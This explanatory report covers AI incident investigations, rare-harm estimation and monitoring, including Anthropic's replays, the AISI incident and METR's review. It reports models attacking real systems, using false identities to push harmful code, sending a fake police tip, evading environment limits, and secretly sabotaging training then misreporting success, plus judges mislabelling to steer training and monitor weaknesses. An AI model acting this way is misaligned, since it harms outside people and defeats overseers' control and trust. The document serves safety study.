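| Information added for Opus 4.7 | Replays in which it still acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct prohibition from the operator | 0% |

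Most of the remaining 23% involved only reading pages or data. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both attacked a real system during a test, but Opus 4.7 mainly assumed that it had permission, whereas Mythos 5 discounted the chance that anything was real. A fix designed for one of these errors might not correct the other.

The replays most undercut the July report's most hopeful observation, that the research model recognised a real company and stopped. When replayed from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original run was probably lucky. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping it, the model would have about an even chance of continuing for another 120 actions. If the chances aren't independent, because whatever keeps it going persists, it could continue for much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

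When the researchers told this model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The testing setup was therefore an important cause, as stated in the July account. Peerally and colleagues object to looking for a single root cause in hospitals, and their objection applies here. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, but a model that stopped when it lost its target might have prevented them too. A fault in the setup therefore doesn't rule out a fault in the model.

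Replays have limits. They begin with a transcript that already contains many questionable actions, which may lead a model to continue in the same style. Another Claude model simulated some of the responses from outside systems, and language models did much of the grading. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect all the conditions similarly.

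### New runs in a simulated setting

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic also built new scenarios and ran eight models through them from the start. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task was outside the permitted systems. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside company's simulated system. A second set gave the model ordinary programming work that it couldn't finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its environment.

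| Model | Severely harmful action in the security task | Attempt to cross the boundary in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The figures in the first column come from 150 runs of the new scenario, not from replays of the incidents. The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, is far too large to be due to chance. But newer models don't consistently do better in this column. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both had higher rates in the security task than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Mythos 5 was much worse than its predecessors.

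The boundary tests fit that description more closely, but they don't single out Mythos 5. Anthropic calls it the model most likely to attempt an escape, although Anthropic's chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. The 82% rate may be high partly because Anthropic based the security scenario on known incidents, two of which involved Mythos 5. A test based on one model's failures is likely to reveal that model's weaknesses more reliably than other models'.

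Even with more runs, these scenarios couldn't show how often a model would harm someone in ordinary use. In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its runs with severe harm, and in the other 24% it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. The results may not even show what a model would do in the same task on the real internet.

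Earlier replays of the incidents gave a similar but less consistent result. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 usually chose less aggressive actions than the original models, but at one point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 held back less often than the original model had.

### The search for a cause in training

If biased reasoning came from training, Anthropic should be able to find where the model learned it. It looked for milder forms of this reasoning in the records of *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. In a typical example, a model noticed it was breaking a rule and argued that the rule didn't apply.

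A classifier found such reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts early in training and 2.0% late in training. This decline counts against the simplest explanation, that training rewarded the habit and made it more common, though a small group of tasks could still have contributed. In certain computer tasks, Mythos 5 excused risky or dishonest actions by saying that the setting was simulated. It did this in 0.65% of early attempts, far more often than other models did late in their training, but the rate fell as training went on. The setting in those tasks really was simulated, so the model may have learned an assumption that was harmless in training but dangerous outside it.

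The best causal evidence comes from a training experiment. In Mythos 5's final training, Anthropic had left out some tasks that teach a model to accept limits, partly because an early version of the tasks seemed to make the model lazier. Researchers later went back to a checkpoint from the middle of training and resumed with a wider set of such tasks. Average scores for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased), were about 2.8 for the new version and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

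Since both versions started from the same checkpoint, this is better evidence than a comparison of two different models. It suggests that more of this training would have reduced the problem, but not that a lack of it caused the problem. The checkpoint already had the tendency, with a score of about 5.2. Anthropic found no single root cause.

The scores come from 12 scenarios that had already elicited biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other models. Choosing scenarios this way can make later models look better, because they may be weak in scenarios that weren't tested. The average score also worsened from about 2.4 for Mythos Preview to 4.0 for Mythos 5, before improving to 1.6 for Mythos 5.1.

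### Other tests and real websites

In a separate incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 in a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it used false identities to press a software developer to accept harmful code. UK AISI's own review, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), concludes that no real-world harm resulted.

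Unlike the July count, this one includes the successes. The rate was 9 in 43, or 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%), so the behaviour was not a fluke in this exercise. Internet access was also intentional here, so the accidental connection in Anthropic's tests can't be the whole explanation.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 again often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent behaviour in models from other companies. This supports the diagnosis of biased reasoning and makes it less likely that one company's training is the only cause.

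They recommend treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that it is being tested. Otherwise, a model could excuse any failure by giving a bad reason for thinking the situation isn't real. Good behavior can also be hard to interpret, because a model may behave well because it has noticed the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models have improved because of better training or because they notice when they are being tested.

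Unwanted actions also occurred outside security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described models exploiting a software flaw on a server, submitting a sensitive form, and working around limits on access to data or websites. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones.

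In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip, which their system marked as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions prohibited several kinds of action, including making purchases and creating accounts, but not submitting forms. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

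This case doesn't clearly add to the evidence of recklessness from the others, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model that had no difficult goal to pursue and was almost instructed to fill in forms. As in the security incidents, a model acted on a real system when it shouldn't have, but Anthropic has published no replays that would show whether the tip had the same cause. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a sensible precaution whatever the cause.

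### OpenAI's new tests from old failures

OpenAI used individual failures mainly to build tests and safeguards. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) concerns a model that can work on one problem for a very long time. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that the existing tests hadn't covered. In one case, its user told it to post results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to submit them publicly. The model got past the restrictions on its environment and posted the results publicly.

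OpenAI paused access and turned such failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions instead of each action alone. The company then replayed a small set of the original situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

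This approach doesn't require a complete explanation, because a test based on the public posting can be useful whether the model misread its instructions, forgot them or prioritised the benchmark. OpenAI also reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. Hospital reviews usually lack this kind of evidence.

OpenAI gives few numbers to support this, however. It doesn't report how many situations it replayed, how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught or how often the monitor interrupted acceptable work. The replays used situations that had inspired the safeguards, so they resemble a test on the discovery set rather than a holdout set. OpenAI also notes that a replay may not lead to the same unwanted action, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the action doesn't recur, the safeguards may have worked, or the model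 may have happened to do something else.

Anthropic has added its own new scenarios to the tests it runs before releasing a model. The boundary tests in ordinary programming work go somewhat beyond the original incidents, so they better test a general claim about recklessness. But the company accepts that its earlier tests hadn't anticipated these failures and that other gaps probably remain.

### A company investigating itself

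Anthropic chose the transcripts, wrote the questions, built the graders and decided what to publish. The September account is less flattering to its models than the July one, which is some reason to trust the revision. Some of the September conclusions are still convenient for Anthropic, including the judgements that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, that the newest models have improved and that current training methods can probably fix the specific problems. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, for example about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

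Outsiders can check part of the work. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, and AISI's findings about the same model are consistent with the diagnosis of biased reasoning. For the other three incidents, readers depend mostly on the company's summaries and selected extracts.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to other transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended, but METR doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. Its October review of Anthropic's risk report was separate. That review relied solely on the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

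## Estimating rare harmful outputs from a limited audit

Anthropic found its incidents by searching records of what its models had already done. Before releasing a model, a developer has to estimate from a limited number of tests how often the model will cause harm in far more uses. If the harm is rare, the tests may not contain any examples of it.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a harmful output. The calculation is the same as for retries of a single prompt, and the chance of this result falls to 5% when the rate of harmful outputs is about 0.0003. In general, the 95% upper bound after *n* tests with no failure is

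1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The developer can therefore rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000. But a rate just below this would still mean almost 30,000 harmful outputs in 100 million similar uses. To rule out more than 10 harmful outputs in that many uses, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

Finding one failure proves that the model can produce the harm, but gives only a rough estimate of how often it does. With one harmful output in 10,000 tests, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, a range that spans a factor of more than 200.

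Even these bounds are too low if the tests aren't independent. An auditor who runs 100 prompts 100 times each gets 10,000 answers but has tried only 100 prompts. If 2% of the prompts in real use always led to harm, a random sample of 100 prompts would miss all of them about 13% of the time. The bounds are also valid only if the tests resemble real use and the judge notices every harmful output. If the judge notices only half, the bounds double.

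*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output each time. It would produce about one harmful output a day. Showing that the rate is that low by counting failures would take about three million tests without a failure, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test.

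### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A single pass or fail reveals little about how likely a model was to fail. A model might refuse one request 99% of the time and another 99.9999% of the time, but a tester who tried each once would probably see two refusals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use such differences in probability to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

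They start with a query's *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that the model's answer to that query shows the behaviour in question. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, typically 100 to 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
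4. Extend the line to predict the highest score among many more queries.

If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the line is

ln *S*(ψ) = *b* − *a*ψ,

where *a* and *b* come from the fit. The riskiest of *n* queries should be near the score that a share 1/*n* of queries exceed. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and converting back to a probability gives

−ln *pₙ* = *C* × *n*^(−1/*a*), with *C* = e^(−*b*/*a*).

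For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance *p* of producing harm, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 cuts −ln *p* by a third, and the method predicts that every further tenfold increase will do the same.

| Number of queries | Chance of harm from the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
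| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

In this example, a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly find no harmful outputs, although a million queries would include some that often produce them.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. In the tail of one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of *S* falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues' only reason for expecting the Gumbel family here is a loose analogy with how language models improve predictably with more training. Evidence that the method is accurate therefore has to come from experiments.

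### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, they had a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries asking how to make or handle the substance. They then used samples of at most 1,000 queries to forecast the results for tens of thousands, and compared the forecasts with the measured results. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

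They forecast three quantities. The first is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries. The second is the share of queries above some threshold, such as 50%. The third is the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers every query once, which is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows the typical factor by which forecasts were too high or too low, converted from the average error on a logarithmic scale.

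| Quantity | Line through the top ten scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 300 |

The riskiest queries predict other risky queries much better than average queries do. But the average error, a factor of 50, is large, and individual errors varied widely. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Larger samples helped. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

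The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They didn't count the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether an essential keyword appeared anywhere. Forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, partly because the probabilities were much larger. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

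A second test of the method covered ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then answered multiple-choice questions under those instructions. Some answers involved gaining power or avoiding being shut down. When no instructions in the sample made such an answer more likely than not, the method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The method's advantage was much larger in the tests with dangerous substances.

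### What the forecasts assume

Using only ten scores makes the forecasts sensitive to luck. In the example above, if the riskiest query in 1,000 had a chance of 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1 in 60 to 1 in 340. Changing one measurement threefold would therefore change the forecast nearly sixfold. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates, which their forecasts lack.

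The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. Developers can approximate this with past conversations or a small trial release, but people who want to misuse a model will change their queries when the first ones fail. The experiments didn't include such people. The experiments also extended the line by a factor of at most about 1,000, because measuring the true values for billions of queries was impractical. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue beyond that, but this is untested.

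Failures with a different cause from the rest are harder to forecast. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model behave completely differently. A sample of 1,000 queries would have only about a 2% chance of including the phrase. If the sample missed it, the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them would not reflect the phrase's effect. The forecast is reliable only if the riskiest queries in the sample fail in much the same way as the riskiest queries in use.

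### Other ways to measure small probabilities

Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) had already addressed a narrower version of the problem. According to Jones and colleagues, the paper estimates how often a particular word, or piece of a word, is the model's most likely next one across artificially generated prompts. This is precise, but most harms can take many forms and need a whole answer to express. Later research has extended the estimates to judgements about complete answers.

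Angell and colleagues address the cost of measuring each query's elicitation probability. They use *importance sampling*, which draws answers from a model that produces harm more often and then corrects for the difference. They make this unsafe model by steering the original one, as Aghzal and colleagues did with the web agent, but towards harmful answers. The estimate from *k* answers is

(1/*k*) Σᵢ [*P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*)] × *h*(*xᵢ*),

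where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to answer *xᵢ*, and *h* is 1 if a judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's probability of harm is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples, the unsafe model would supply about 100 harmful answers to work from, while the original would probably supply none.

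On small open-weight models, these estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That comparison can check only probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also report some far smaller values, including one of 5 in a trillion. Those values depend on the unsafe model producing every important kind of harmful answer that the original model could. If the unsafe model almost never produces one of those kinds, the estimate will usually be too low.

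The judge's rare mistakes matter more with repeated sampling, as in Broadwater and Broadwater's test. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it answered each 10,000 times. But a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would, after that many tries, flag about 63% of requests that the model always answered safely.

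Their most useful finding for auditors is how much wording matters. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rephrasing. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the typical effect, but a small probability for one wording is still weak evidence about the request in general.

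Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the highest probability among the rest, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rephrasings at random, so different versions of the same request would have ended up in both sets, and the larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller one.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method called RareTrap that needs only prompts and answers. It divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. To study answers of extreme length, for instance, it draws random prompts, keeps the tenth that produce the longest answers, and makes small changes to those. It keeps only changed prompts whose answers are still at least as long as the cutoff,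 then selects the longest tenth again. If it takes three such steps before 30% of the prompts pass the final threshold, the estimated probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 in 10,000.

Eshra and colleagues used their method, RareTrap, to estimate from as few as 200 tests how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. Such answers waste computing power but are much easier to measure than most harms. RareTrap builds its prompts from randomly chosen pieces of words, so the estimated probabilities don't describe how often this happens when people use the models. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method for comparing models under the same conditions. The estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently.

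According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI's *deployment simulation* instead estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations that resemble real use, but it becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

### Searches by auditing agents

Auditors can also search for harmful behaviour deliberately. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri uses one language model to test another in long simulated conversations and tasks. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has built investigator agents for similar searches. An agent can try many situations and pursue the promising ones, so it can find behaviour that random tests would almost always miss.

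This makes the share of searches that succeed hard to interpret. A model's rate of harm in one kind of situation contributes to its overall rate only as often as the situation comes up:

harms per use from this situation = how often it arises × how often the model then causes harm.

Suppose an agent finds a scenario in which a model causes harm in 60% of runs. In 100 million conversations, that scenario leads to 60,000 harmful outputs if it arises in one conversation in a thousand, but only six if it arises in one in ten million. The search results would be the same in both cases because they contain no information about how often the scenario arises.

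A failed search is also ambiguous. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find behaviour too rare to matter, or miss common behaviour by testing the wrong inputs. If an agent finds nothing in 1,000 attempts, the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply, because the attempts are neither independent nor drawn from real use.

### From a striking transcript to a measurement

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote fictional scenarios, ran them with Petri, read the transcripts and revised the scenarios to look for more serious failures. They argue that individual cases found this way are valuable because they give researchers something definite to measure, and describe the cases as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models".

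In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project that plans to remove a model's internal representations of its own states. Gemini has objected, and the project's leader has overruled it. Gemini then replaces a file the training program needs with one full of zeros, so the training runs normally but removes nothing. It reports success and admits what it did only when the leader asks specific questions about the run.

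Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of its 20 runs (95% interval about 34% to 74%). Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did. However, 20 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Most of the models interfered openly in some runs, for example by pausing the work and telling the team.

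The comparison between models is weaker than it appears. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have exposed failures in other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test more often than any other model did, in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there are too few runs to tell whether suspecting a test made a difference.

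A second scenario shows how much an analyst's conclusion can depend on which transcript they read. A company founder asks an agent to help hide a suspicious $35,000 payment from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the payment from a file. In another it refused to send investors a misleading figure, and in a third it warned the investors, against the founder's wishes. GPT-5.5 tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

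The best support for the anchor-point argument is a case that led to a controlled experiment. While reading transcripts, the researchers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, sometimes mislabeled other Claude models that had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. They suspected that it was trying to influence how developers would use the label. To test this, they gave judges 18 transcripts in which a model had clearly refused and asked whether the model had complied. They varied only the sentence explaining what would happen to the labels.

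When told that developers would use "non-compliant" examples to train models out of such behaviour, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered "compliant" in 85.6% of 90 attempts. The rate fell to 16.7% when it was told this about "compliant" examples instead, and was 27.8% when it was told neither. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same change from "non-compliant" to "compliant" cut the rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and correct answers stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

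A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of attempts, mostly because it declined to choose. The size of the effect in other settings is unknown, because the 90 attempts covered only 18 transcripts and the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. That choice could explain the much lower rates for other companies' models. The experiment still replaced a suspicion about a few odd labels with a causal claim that others can test on new transcripts.

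### A thousand false alarms

Developers often use language models to monitor other models after release. When harm is rare, most of the alarms raised by even an accurate monitor can be false. Suppose a developer runs a monitor on a million transcripts, 10 of which are harmful. If the monitor catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless transcripts, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real.

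In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*),

where *r* is the share of transcripts that are harmful, *s* is the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* is its false alarm rate. When *r* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *s*.

| False alarm rate | False alarms in a million transcripts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
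| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 90% |

A thousand false alarms can be acceptable if people read them all. At ten minutes each, one person would need about a month to read them and would find nine real cases out of a million transcripts. But someone who has just read 100 harmless transcripts in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly.

A developer also can't estimate the amount of harm from the number of alarms. The number of false alarms varies by about 32 from one batch of a million transcripts to another, which is more than the number of harmful ones. And if the true false alarm rate is 0.11% instead of 0.10%, there will be 100 extra alarms, which could look like a large rise in harm.

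A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts that reach it, only 10 of the 1,000 false alarms remain. If it also catches 90% of the harmful transcripts that reach it, both monitors flag about 8 of the original 10. But this assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on a model's own account of what it is doing, a misleading account can cause both to make the same mistake. Even a second stage can produce many false alarms. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for incidents, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have meant about 9,200 transcripts wrongly flagged.

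Finding out what a monitor misses is harder. In the example, one harmful transcript remains among the roughly 999,000 that the monitor didn't flag. Someone who read 10,000 of these at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. If they found nothing, the upper bound would be 3 in 10,000, or about 300 missed cases. Developers can instead plant harmful transcripts and count how many the monitor catches, but this measures only its performance on the kinds of harm they thought to plant. The mislabelling experiment suggests that a judge's mistakes can cluster in particular kinds of transcript, so an average over planted cases could be misleading.

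### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers can't count the worst outcomes, because no model has caused a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. They have to combine tests, monitoring and reasoning into an argument about the risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 was "very low, but not fully negligible". In a later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

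Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. It treats misalignment that appears only in certain situations as a separate case. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in several of these cases. The limitations it lists include that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

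In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment part of the report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

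A reviewer can doubt an assessment's methods and still agree with its conclusion. Suppose an assessment would conclude that the risk is low 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when it is higher. That conclusion would raise the odds that the risk is low by only about a fifth. An audit too small to detect the difference it is meant to detect has the same weakness. Reviewers can still believe the risk is low for other reasons, as Jurkovic and colleagues did, but their main reason will weaken as models become more capable.

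Individual examples also led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They read these examples in Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had withheld them from the public version. A few examples can't establish how often a monitor fails, but they can disprove a claim that it reliably catches some kind of behaviour, or reveal a gap that no average would show. People who read only the public report couldn't make the same correction, and they can't judge how serious the gaps are because the examples remain secret.

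The review was relatively brief. Anthropic removed nothing from it, and Jurkovic and colleagues say the company's comments led to minor changes that didn't alter their conclusions.
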